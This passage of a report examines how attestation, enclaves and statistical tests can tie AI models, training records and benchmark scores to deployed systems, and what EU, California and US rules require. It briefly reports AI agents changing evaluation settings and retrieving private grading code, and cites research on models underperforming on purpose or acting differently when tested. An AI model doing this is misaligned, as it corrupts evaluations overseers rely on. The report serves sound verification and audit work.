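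| Quantizing Llama-3.1-8B | 774 s | 813 s | 5% |
| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 13% |
| A 50-question chat with Llama-3.1-8B | 227 s | 256 s | 13% |

Chantasantitam and colleagues give lower percentages, such as 42.5% for the BookCorpus statistic, because they divide the extra time by the new total. The relative overhead is highest for simple jobs, since hashing a record takes about the same time whatever the program does with it. When the dataset fitted in memory, the overhead for the training entry was negligible.

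The fine-tuning entry is the most useful one for provenance. It could support Firm B's whole claim without revealing the weights or the documents. Because the program hashes every record it reads, the entry would also expose undeclared data, which replaying a sample of steps can easily miss. It covers only that run, so the parent model needs its own entry. Like other records that identify data by hash, it does not show whether the data's owners gave permission.

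### Proof that a guardrail ran

AI agents are models that carry out tasks with software tools. They often run behind a guardrail, a program that screens requests and replies. Users cannot tell whether a developer runs the guardrail it advertises. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) put a public guardrail program in an enclave rented from Amazon. The enclave measures that program, then loads the developer's private agent. Each attestation binds the program's measurement to a request and a reply.

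The check failed every time the team changed a line of the guardrail's code, a byte of the attestation or the reply. Guardrail checks and replies took 25 to 38 per cent longer with the enclave than without it. The rented enclave machine cost $0.19 an hour, about 18 times as much as an ordinary machine that could run the agent.

Jin and colleagues warn users not to treat this as proof of safety. Guardrails make mistakes, and Llama Guard 3, one of the two they tried, caught only 54 per cent of the unsafe examples in their test. A dishonest developer could also study the public guardrail and look for ways around it.

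The attestation is also weak evidence of which model answered. The agent used GPT-5.1 through an outside service, and the guardrail also went through an outside service when it consulted Llama Guard. The measured program determines which services the agent contacts, but the user has to trust those services to run the models they advertise.

### Releasing weights only to approved hardware

Enclaves can also protect a model's maker from its customers. A bank may insist on running a model on its own servers, where the maker has no technical way to stop the bank from copying the weights. In September, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released a draft standard for this situation, the Weight Custody Manifest (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). Under the standard, the weights stay encrypted until the bank's machine passes an attestation.

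The model's maker and the custodian of its decryption key sign a manifest that identifies the weights and lists the approved programs by their measurements. When the bank's enclave requests the key, the custodian's service sends a single-use challenge. The enclave returns evidence from its processor and, if the manifest requires it, from its GPU. If the evidence matches the challenge and the manifest, the service encrypts the key so that only that enclave can open it. The enclave must renew its permission regularly, or stop serving the model and erase the key.

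OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, but its public demonstration runs both sides in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. All 91 checks in the public test suite pass, but they use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, OPAQUE's Imran Siddique calls the suite a self-test, not an independent certification. The demonstration is good evidence that the software applies its rules correctly, but it doesn't test whether real hardware would keep the weights secret.

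The main benefit for provenance would be fewer undocumented derivatives, because a customer who can decrypt the weights only inside an approved program cannot fine-tune them elsewhere. But the customer owns the machine, so the scheme depends on hardware that its owner cannot break into.

### The key extractions of October 2025

Attestation depends on the signing key never leaving the chip. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University used physical access to extract attestation keys from fully updated machines, which undermined attestation reports from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA hardware.

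According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, researchers forged an Intel quote with nonsensical measurements, and it still verified at Intel's highest trust level. In a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, the researchers said NVIDIA's attestation failed because it depends on the processor's enclave. CyberInsider reported that they also impersonated attested GPUs.

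Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* describes enclaves as supposed to offer protection even from someone who controls all of a machine's software. The researchers, however, had physical access to the machine. They did not break the mathematics of signatures, which protects a report only while the key remains secret.

The researchers notified Intel, AMD and NVIDIA between April and August 2025. Intel replied in *TEE.fail* (2025) that it still considers such physical attacks out of scope. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD also called them out of scope and planned no fix, and that there was no evidence of anyone using the attack in the wild.

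AMD has since made an exception for a different attack that also requires physical access. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes dated December 2025 as an extra layer of defence, but AMD still considers the attack outside its threat model.

A 2026 result is harder for AMD to exclude. Tom's Hardware reported that researchers at ETH Zurich had shown that a malicious cloud operator could forge AMD's attestation reports without physical access, and that their method worked every time. SEV-SNP is meant to protect customers from such an operator.

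Updates can fix many firmware flaws, and verifiers can reject reports from machines that have not installed them. But an update does not restore trust in reports that a vulnerable machine has already signed. People may rely on a training record for years, and if researchers later find a flaw in the machine that produced it, the record loses much of its value as evidence of provenance. The developer can replace it only by training the model again.

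### When the party making the claim owns the machine

Physical attacks are a smaller problem when enclaves are used for privacy, which is their main use. A hospital that rents a protected server wants to keep patient records from the cloud company. The company owns the machine, but it has little to gain from reading the records and would lose customers if caught. The main physical threat is a rogue employee, whom the company has good reason to guard against.

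The party making a provenance claim often owns the machine. If Firm B wants customers to believe a false history, it has the hardware and plenty of time to tamper with it. Locks and guards do not help, because Firm B controls them.

A forger also has more machines to choose from than a data thief does. An attacker who wants the hospital's records has to reach the machine that holds them, while Firm B can forge a training record with a key from any machine whose reports its customers accept. It can then use that key to sign as many false records as it likes. As Pogorelec notes of the Weight Custody Manifest, a valid signature does not reveal whether someone has stolen the key. The chip's maker can revoke a stolen key, but only after somebody discovers the theft.

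The designs for signed model histories do not solve this problem. Chantasantitam and colleagues used a formal verification tool to check their protocol against an opponent who controls the server's software, but they excluded physical attacks. Duddu and colleagues distrust everything the prover controls except the enclave, and rely on the manufacturer to protect the enclave's keys. Both designs should stop a dishonest administrator, but not an owner who can extract a key.

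Firm B could instead train on servers rented from a large cloud company, which it could not physically access. The customer would then need to know where the machine was, and *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that hardware attestation does not show this. The cloud company could sign a statement that a particular machine was in its data centre. Amazon's enclaves come close to this because Amazon supplies the machines and certifies the attestations, but the verifier has to trust Amazon for both.

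A quote from Firm B's own machine is still better evidence than its signed statement, because forging a quote takes deliberate fraud and considerable skill, while Firm B could make a false statement just by filling in a form carelessly. A quote is probably enough for an ordinary commercial claim, but it is much less reassuring when the maker could lose a large lawsuit or has a government's resources behind it.

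### Unread code, expected values and large clusters

Even perfectly secure hardware would only identify the program that ran. Siddique describes an approved program that passes attestation even though it contains a working function for exporting weights. Duddu and colleagues similarly note that an attestation can confirm that a program used a privacy-protecting training method, but not that the programmers implemented it correctly. Bicakci, who proposes enclaves for AI systems that help assess grant applications, warns that attestation "does not certify that the model made a good decision".

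Somebody therefore has to read the code. Anyone can do that for a public program, but AI companies usually keep their training software secret. A company could show it to an auditor who endorses the measurement, but customers would have to trust the auditor. The company could also load the secret part after the measurement. Jin and colleagues did this with the private agent, and they warn that the unmeasured part must not be able to bypass the measured code.

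The verifier must also get the expected values from somebody it trusts. NVIDIA supplies them for its own firmware. Customers can compute the value for a training program only if they can rebuild an identical disk image from the published code. For a dataset, the hash might come from the copyright owner or a research institute. Duddu and colleagues rely on outside certificates for this, and their prototype hard-codes the list of approved enclaves in the verifier. The prover should not choose the list. Each software update changes the measurement, so somebody must also keep the list current and remove versions with known flaws.

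Attesting training on a large cluster is harder still. Chantasantitam and colleagues trained only GPT-2 from scratch, on one H100 GPU, and left distributed training to future work. Asad and Grunseid used a server that could encrypt the links among its eight GPUs, but they measured its speed and did not test its security.

Confidential mode also prevents GPUs in different servers from exchanging data directly over the network, as they normally do. The data instead has to pass through the processor at each end, over an encrypted connection that carries only about 10 gigabytes a second. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this would slow training across several servers. A newer standard, TDISP, could restore the direct route, but the hardware and drivers they used did not yet support it.

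A cluster also produces a lot of evidence to check. With eight GPUs in each server, 8,000 GPUs would need 8,000 reports, plus those from the enclaves on 1,000 servers. *C8s* makes checking easier by combining the processor and GPU evidence for each server. The verifier would still need to establish that the final weights came from those servers and no others. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that each machine could sign for its share of the data, but say that the effect of corrupted machines needs further study.

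## Can a test result be tied to the system people actually use?

An enclave can show that a particular program tested a particular model, but customers want to know about the model they will be using. A company that advertises a test score makes four claims:

- Model: the score belongs to the model the company names.
- Test: the model answered the questions in the named test.
- Procedure: the company ran and marked the test as it describes.
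- System on offer: customers get the same system that took the test.

The test procedure can affect a score as much as the model does. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, without worked examples, and it scored 58.9 per cent. The published score is 66.7 per cent, and they attribute the gap to the prompts, which included five worked examples in the published test.

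### Reflection 70B and Llama 4 Maverick

In September 2024 Matt Shumer, who ran the start-up HyperWrite, released Reflection 70B, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. He called it the world's best open model and published scores that rivalled those of leading commercial models. Anyone could download the weights and repeat the tests. Within days, the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis reported that the downloaded model did worse than the original Llama 3.1 70B.

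Shumer blamed a faulty upload and gave testers access to a private API. The API did better, though not as well as he had first claimed, and outsiders could not establish that it was running the model in the files. Some users concluded from its replies that it was passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, denied this. In October he published an account that attributed part of the inflation in two mathematics scores to a bug in the marking code.

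In April 2025 Meta advertised a score of 1,417 for Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The score put it in second place, but a note in Meta's announcement explained that it belonged to an experimental chat version. People who downloaded the public weights noticed that the version on LMArena wrote longer answers, with far more emojis, than the one they had downloaded. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, then added the public version, which ranked 32nd.

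Some leaderboards mark results that their host has rerun. SWE-bench, which tests models on real software bugs, has used a "checked" label for entries whose output its own team reproduced, and the ARC Prize Foundation has distinguished scores it verified itself from those that developers report. A rerun is a good check on the model, the test and the procedure, and a rerun exposed Reflection 70B. It would not have helped with Llama 4, because LMArena had collected the votes itself. The score was genuine, but the public could not download the model that was tested.

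### Bound and unbound claims

Meta used one name for two versions of a model. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, argue that this ambiguity is normal for AI systems that companies run on their own servers. A request to a named model reaches a configuration that includes the weights, hidden instructions, safety filters, search tools, settings, software and chips, and the company can change any of these without changing the name.

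In April 2025, for example, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. The model's name stayed the same, so researchers who had tested GPT-4o shortly before the update could not tell whether their results still applied.

Ristea and Mavroudis use the term referential stability for the property that was missing. A name i is stable over a context C, such as all American customers during May, if every request in that context reaches the same configuration s:

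r(i; c) = s, for every c in C

Here c is a single request, and r is whatever mechanism leads from the name to a system. A claim is bound if its name is stable over the whole context in which people will rely on the claim. The version-control system Git lets programmers choose how stable a name to use. A commit's name is a hash of its contents, so it always leads to the same code, while a branch's name leads to its latest commit.

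Binding a test result to a system does not make the result correct, because the test may have been flawed. Without binding, even if the result is correct for the system that was tested, nobody can tell whether that is the system they are using. If a second laboratory fails to reproduce an unbound result, it cannot tell whether the first laboratory made a mistake or the company changed the system. Similarly, a regulator that certified the system must either repeat the audit on a schedule or hope that the company will report every relevant change.

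### What OpenAI's system_fingerprint field showed

OpenAI's older Chat Completions API returns a short code called `system_fingerprint` with each answer. OpenAI says the code identifies the configuration that produced the answer, and advises developers to treat a new value as a sign that the system has changed. It has not published exactly what determines the value.

Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the code could serve as a stable reference. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they sent the same prompt to six model names in batches of 100 requests. They kept the account, internet address, random seed and settings the same, so any variation had to come from OpenAI's side. They recorded 11,600 values for each name, or 69,600 in all.

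| Model name | Distinct values | Share of the commonest value |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 77 | 14.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4.1 | 223 | 7.2% |

Four of the names include a date, and OpenAI documents dated names as fixed versions. Even for the most stable of these, two answers picked at random from the two months would share a code at most 18.8 per cent of the time. An auditor therefore can't use the code to show that a system is the one tested last month. The figures also suggest that OpenAI serves each name from many configurations at once and keeps changing which ones it uses.

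The codes do not show that the weights changed. OpenAI could produce a new code by moving a request to a different type of chip or updating its software, without changing the weights. The study counted codes and did not measure whether the answers changed with them. Ristea and Mavroudis define a name as unstable only if it leads to materially different configurations, and a count of undocumented codes cannot establish that. Their conclusion that the field is not a usable reference is well supported, but the stronger claim that OpenAI keeps altering its dated models in ways that matter would need other evidence.

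The codes seem to contain some information about the model version. The undated name gpt-4o, which pointed to the August 2024 version according to OpenAI's documentation, shared 121 of its 137 codes with that version and none with the May or November 2024 versions. But OpenAI now lists the field containing these codes as deprecated, and its newer Responses API omits it.

### How outsiders test for a swapped model

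A customer can also compare a service's answers with answers from a source they trust. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed a statistical test that needs only the text:

1. Choose some prompts, such as 25 short extracts from Wikipedia to be continued.
2. Collect about ten continuations of each from the trusted source and ten from the service, using the same settings.
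3. Compare pairs of continuations of the same prompt, and count the positions at which they have the same token or character.
4. Add the average for pairs from the trusted source to the average for pairs from the service, and subtract twice the average for mixed pairs. The result is the distance between the two sources.
5. Shuffle the continuations between the two sources many times and recalculate. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the real one.

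Suppose two continuations from the trusted source match at 12 positions on average, two from the service also match at 12, and a pair with one from each matches at only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If both sources ran the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

In simulations, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent for models that the team had compressed or watermarked. In the summer of 2024, the team then tested 31 commercial endpoints, each offering one of four Llama models, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Even the most expensive audit cost less than a dollar. A provider may have compressed the model to save money or set it up incorrectly, so a failure did not necessarily mean fraud. However, only two of the nine providers had disclosed changes that would alter the output. Liang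 co-founded one of the nine, Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection and says the team shared no results with any provider before publication.

The test can detect a difference but cannot identify which model produced it. Asking the model to identify itself is unreliable. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) found that Microsoft's Phi-3-mini claimed to be GPT-4. Their tool instead sends up to eight questions, chosen because the answers vary a lot between models but little between different set-ups of the same model. A classifier then picks the most likely model from a database. It identified 42 model versions with more than 95 per cent accuracy, even without access to the hidden instructions or settings.

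### What these tests miss

The hardest substitution to detect is a compressed copy of the same model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish the output of four models from that of their 8-bit copies. Accuracy stayed between about 49 and 52 per cent, where guessing gives 50. Earlier researchers had used the same kind of classifier to tell different models apart with about 98 per cent accuracy. Benchmarks were little better at detecting compression. On MMLU, Llama-3-70B scored 78.2 per cent and its compressed copy 77.8 per cent.

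Cai and colleagues also found that the equality test did no better than chance when a provider used the compressed copy for only 20 per cent of requests. With the smaller models, it rarely detected compression even when every answer came from the compressed copy. This conflicts with Gao and colleagues' finding that the test was good at detecting 8-bit copies. Cai and colleagues do not explain the difference.

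Comparing the probabilities that a model gives to each token is more sensitive, but the auditor needs their own copy of the weights, and many providers do not return the probabilities. Different chips and software also shift these probabilities slightly. Every kind of test also depends on the provider treating an auditor like any other customer. A provider could instead recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

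The most recent test is also very cheap. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use the fact that models asked to choose a number, letter or colour at random have characteristic favourites. They ask each of five such questions 50 times and compare the counts with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted source. This gives a p-value for each question, and they combine the five:

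T = average of tan[π(½ − pⱼ)]  
combined p = ½ − arctan(T)/π

The formula gives a very small p-value so much weight that one revealing question can outweigh four uninformative ones. If four questions give p = 0.5 and one gives p = 0.001, T is about 64 and the combined p-value is 0.005. The ordinary average of the five p-values is 0.4.

In October they reported results for 16 current models, substituting each one for every other, which made 240 swaps. For the four models they examined most closely, the test was right more than 99.5 per cent of the time. An audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048, plus at most $0.96 to collect the stored answers for one of those models.

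A service that fails the test has not necessarily swapped the model. Miao and colleagues found that a change of settings alone could cause a failure, and they present the test as a check on behaviour, not on weights. An honest reseller might also fail if the model's maker changes the official system, because the stored answers can become outdated. At the 5 per cent threshold the team used, about one honest service in 20 would fail by chance. The combined p-value can't fall below 0.0001, because the software replaces anything smaller. The test is therefore good for deciding which resellers deserve a closer look, but a buyer would want further evidence before accusing one of fraud.

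### An audit of shadow APIs

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied the older tests to shadow APIs, which are third-party services that sell access to commercial models without documenting where the answers come from. These services often sell in countries where the models' makers do not. The team found 17 of them in the code behind 187 research papers, 116 of which had been accepted by conferences or journals. If a service supplied the wrong model, the papers that relied on it may contain results about a model their authors never used.

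The team audited eight models at each of three services between September and December 2025. It also tried the methods on six endpoints of its own to estimate their error rates. Three of these endpoints were honest, and three imitated substitutions that the audit had suggested. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3 per cent of honest cases and missed 5 per cent of substitutions. The equality test wrongly flagged 4.7 per cent and missed 18.7 per cent.

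Of the 24 commercial endpoints, 11 (45.83 per cent) failed LLMmap's check, because their answers most resembled those of a different model from the one on sale:

| Model on sale | Closest match | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | 2 |
| GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | 2 |
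| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma 2 9B | 1 |

Some of these results are convincing. The two endpoints that sold DeepSeek-Reasoner but resembled the cheaper-to-run DeepSeek-Chat also did much worse on reasoning problems. The GPT-4o mini endpoint that resembled Qwen2.5-7B failed the equality test on both benchmarks.

Other matches are doubtful. In four of the 11 cases, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the one on sale, which a reseller trying to save money would have little reason to supply. The two GPT-5 endpoints that resembled GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics competition, where a nine-billion-weight model from 2024 should have done far worse. LLMmap returns the closest model in its database, so those endpoints may have run a model missing from the database, or GPT-5 with unusual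 instructions. The error rates from the controlled trial don't resolve these doubts because the team knew which models it was using.

Zhang and colleagues accept that a match supports a conclusion about the model but does not prove it, and that a mismatch does not show what the seller intended. They also limit their findings to the three services they tested. The 11 failures are strong evidence that this market is unreliable, but weaker evidence that resellers swapped the model in 45.83 per cent of cases.

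A service can also match the official model and still perform much worse. All three services matched on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but their versions scored about 37 per cent on medical exam questions, compared with 83.8 per cent for Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the genuine model with little or no time for reasoning. If they are right, customers received the advertised weights, but no published score applied to the system they were using.

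### Signing each answer

*AEX* would give customers a signature on every exchange. The customer includes a random number in the request. The provider hashes the request and the complete answer, signs both hashes, and attaches the signature to the reply. The customer recalculates the hashes and checks them. When an answer arrives in pieces, the hash of each piece feeds into the next calculation, so the check also detects missing or reordered pieces.

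Requests often pass through intermediaries that have good reasons to change them, such as adding a company's own instructions. In *AEX*, an approved intermediary signs a receipt that links the original request's hash to the changed request's hash. The customer can then distinguish a declared change from a secret one.

If model makers signed their answers, the signatures would be most useful against dishonest resellers. A request normally names the model, so if a reseller changed the name to a cheaper model's, the signature would cover a different request from the one the customer sent. The customer could detect this immediately, without hundreds of test questions.

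The signature does not identify the model, and it cannot show whether the provider added hidden instructions or consulted other documents. It gives the customer signed evidence of what the provider sent, which could be valuable in a dispute, but the customer must still take the provider's word for which system is on offer. The design is at an early stage. The prototype ran on one computer with a simulated provider, where checking an answer typically took between 0.5 and 1.5 milliseconds.

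### A test inside an enclave

The most complete design for connecting a test score to a system in use comes from Schnabl and colleagues, who run both the test and the finished service in enclaves. Their protocol works as follows:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and questions.
2. An enclave starts, creates an encryption key, and publishes a signed report of its software and that key.
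3. The model's maker and the auditor check the report. The maker then encrypts the weights so that only the enclave can read them, and the auditor does the same with the code and questions.
4. The enclave decrypts everything, runs the test, and produces one overall result.
5. It signs a report that binds the hashes of the model, code and questions to that result, and publishes the report in a transparency log.
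6. Later, another enclave offers the model to customers. It compares the hash of the weights with the published report, and refuses to run if they differ. It signs each answer with a link to the test result.

The maker never sees the questions and the auditor never sees the weights, so neither has to trust the other with valuable material, as one side must in most audits. Steps 4 and 5 cover the model, the test and the procedure, while step 6 covers the system on offer. A zero-knowledge proof could also tie a score to a committed model without relying on special hardware, but it would take far more computation.

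The model and test code run in a sandbox, separate from the software that signs the result. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026) quotes OpenAI's report that in July five of its agents changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code on the company's research computers.

The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no access to graphics chips at the time. The enclave also had too little memory for the ordinary version of Llama-3.1-8B, so Schnabl and colleagues used a copy compressed to 4 bits per weight. They tested it on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering exam questions, summaries and harmful requests. For comparison, they ran the same copy on an ordinary server with the same number of processor cores, and the 16-bit version on an NVIDIA L40S graphics chip.

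| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | Graphics chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of the weights | 4-bit | 4-bit | 16-bit |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU score | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

At these speeds, a test with 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the enclave and 8 minutes on the graphics chip. By the paper's prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics chip. The paper gives 21.7 times, but that figure is for the ordinary processor. Nearly all of the slowdown came from not using a graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues think that protected graphics chips could reduce the overhead to as little as five times, and it may be possible to reduce it further. When Cai and colleagues ran a similar model on a protected H100 with 64 simultaneous requests, the chip processed only 3 per cent fewer tokens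 per second than it did without protection.

The compressed copy is a more serious problem for relying on the score. In an optional first stage of the protocol, an enclave compresses the model and signs a report linking the two versions. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a company could then offer customers the full model and present the test of the compressed copy as a good approximation. Their own results give reason to doubt this, since the two versions scored 7.5 points apart on MMLU, although the test of the full model also allowed longer inputs. The signed report proves that the copy came from the full model but doesn't prove that it behaves the same way, so a customer who uses the full model should want a test of that model.

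If a company adds hidden instructions or a safety filter outside the enclave, customers will use a system that nobody tested, even though the weights match. To tie the test result to the system customers use, the signed report would have to cover everything around the weights too, and the company would need a new report each time it changed any of it. For a service that changes weekly, the expense of repeated testing may be a bigger obstacle than the enclave.

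### Accurate records of misleading tests

Suppose a model can answer 60 per cent of the questions on a test without having seen them, and a fifth of the questions were in its training data with their answers. If it memorised that fifth, it will score 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60 = 68 per cent, and an enclave would correctly attest that score. Keeping the questions secret is the best protection, and the protocol above allows this, but most well-known benchmarks are public. Outsiders can seldom prove that a model trained on a particular page, so they usually cannot prove that it trained on a particular question.

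A test can also be the wrong one for the claim. Schnabl and colleagues used ToxicChat, a collection of real users' messages, as one of their benchmarks. Only 1.78 per cent of its prompts were attempts to get round a model's safeguards, or about nine in a sample of 500. A good result would therefore provide little evidence that a model resists such attempts, however securely the enclave recorded it. It is up to the auditor and the regulator to choose the test, and a signature only identifies which one they chose.

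Selective reporting is harder to see, because each published result may be accurate. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private model versions on LMArena before it released Llama 4. As with proofs of scores, a company that publishes only the best of many results overstates how good its model is. A transparency log would not correct this, because it would not record the company's private tests.

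The last difficulty is that a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. Schnabl and colleagues cite research showing that language models can deliberately underperform in evaluations. A model might also refuse harmful requests more carefully when it appears to be under test. The weights in the test and in the product would be identical, and every hash would match, but the result would still not predict how the model treats customers. Enclaves can hide the questions from the company that made the model, but the model itself has to process them to produce answers. Auditors can make a test look more like ordinary use, and they can compare its results with the model's behaviour after release.

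## What evidence do laws and proposed agreements ask for?

Few laws require any of the technical evidence described so far. The main duties in the European Union and California rely on the developer's own account of its model, which regulators can sometimes inspect. American federal contractors mostly vouch for their suppliers in writing.

### Duties in the European Union and California

Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template has them name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10 per cent of the internet domains they scraped, by amount of content. They don't have to list individual works, so an author could learn that a developer had scraped a particular website, but not whether it had used her article.

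Developers must also write technical documentation, which covers the origin of the data, how they selected it and the computing used for training. They don't have to publish it but must give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Developers of free, open-source models must still provide the summary, but they are exempt from the documentation unless their model poses a systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

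The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. From August 2026, the Act lets it fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An inspector who compares the documentation with the company's internal records has a fair chance of finding a false entry. An expert who can examine only the model would have much less evidence to work with.

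The EU's voluntary code of practice from July 2025 comes closest to asking for a cryptographic record. Its documentation form has a field for the names of any parent models and another for evidence of the model's authenticity. The form suggests a secure hash as that evidence, but a hash would identify only the finished files.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to describe their training data on their websites. The description covers twelve points, including who owns the datasets and whether they contain copyrighted material. A company that fine-tunes an existing system must describe only the data it used for fine-tuning and need not name the parent model. A company that distilled a rival's model would have to disclose that it used synthetic data, but not which model produced it. The law does not provide for inspections or set its own penalty.

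The AI developer xAI sued over AB 2013 in December 2025, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets and compels it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to block the law while the case continued.

SB 53, another California law that took effect in January, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report on each new or substantially modified model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law does not require an outside audit. It bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

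SB 53 does not require information about training data or parent models. However, its computing threshold counts the original training together with later fine-tuning, so a company that builds on someone else's model may need to find out how much computing was used to train that model.

SB 53 requires a new report when a model is substantially modified, but it requires a justification only when a large developer changes its safety framework. Ristea and Mavroudis describe the law more broadly, as requiring developers to disclose and justify any substantial modification of a system. They are right that both SB 53 and the AI Act assume people can tell which system a document is about.

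| Duty | Evidence the law accepts | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| EU summary of training content | Public declaration | The AI Office |
| EU technical documentation | Document open to inspection | The AI Office and national authorities |
| EU duties for systemic-risk models | The developer's own tests and documents | The Commission, or experts it appoints |
| California AB 2013 | Public declaration | The law names nobody |
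| California SB 53 | Public declarations, and reports to a state office | The attorney general, in court |

### Federal rules that turn on ancestry

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees recommended that a model's ancestry decide whether the government could use it. Their 12 recommendations include a standard for where models come from, an AI bill of materials, and a ban on Chinese-developed models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). The ban would have a narrow waiver process, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

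In the foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairmen compare Chinese models to the Huawei network equipment that Congress later paid to remove. They add that models are much harder to trace, because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) identifies the models' origin, data and training as central subjects of the investigation, which began in April.

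The committees found out which models companies were running mostly by asking them. They requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker, Anysphere, and studied the companies' written answers and internal evaluations. Bot Mutiny recounts that Airbnb was using customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen, including in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day. DoorDash reported using 25 Chinese model families above a threshold of $5,000 in computing costs. For Composer 2, the committees cited Anysphere's technical report and press coverage.

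These companies answered a congressional inquiry, and House committees can issue subpoenas. A contracting officer has less power over a supplier that wants to hide a model's origin.

A narrower rule on ancestry already exists. In an order dated July and published in October, the Department of Homeland Security told federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove the ones they had. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". Agencies can request exceptions from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that private businesses may still use DeepSeek.

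That wording is hard to apply to some derivatives. In 2025 DeepSeek released several models it had made by training Qwen and Meta's Llama on answers from its own R1. The order would probably cover a product built on one of those, because DeepSeek made and published the weights. But if an American company trained Llama on R1's answers itself, none of the weights would have come from DeepSeek, and it is unclear whether the company would have used a "DeepSeek implementation". Many of the order's stated reasons concern data that reaches servers in China, which need not happen when an agency runs a downloaded copy on its own machines. But the order also warns that the models themselves may contain malware or other vulnerabilities.

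The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges many federal purchases, has taken a broader approach in its new contract clause for language models, which took effect on 19 October. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, contractors show compliance by passing the terms on to subcontractors, collecting "subcontractor attestations" and documenting their due diligence. These attestations are statements by suppliers, not reports signed by a chip. Contractors must also notify the government of a material violation within 72 hours.

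The clause distinguishes open-weight models, whose training code and data are not public, from fully open models, whose code and datasets anyone can inspect. Contractors need not pass on the terms about origin and foreign control for fully open models or open-source components. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and NVIDIA had objected that an earlier draft might exclude open-source AI. GSA adopted some of the public comments and issued the clause for immediate use ahead of formal rulemaking, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

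GSA's clause does not apply if the contractor uses a language model only in its internal systems. The chairmen's proposed ban on Chinese models in contract work might go further and cover a contractor whose programmers used Composer 2 to write software for an agency, even if the agency never used the model.

### What could a contractor show?

Suppose an agency asks a contractor to demonstrate that its model has no Chinese ancestor. The available evidence depends on how the contractor obtained the model:

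| How the contractor got the model | What it could show | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
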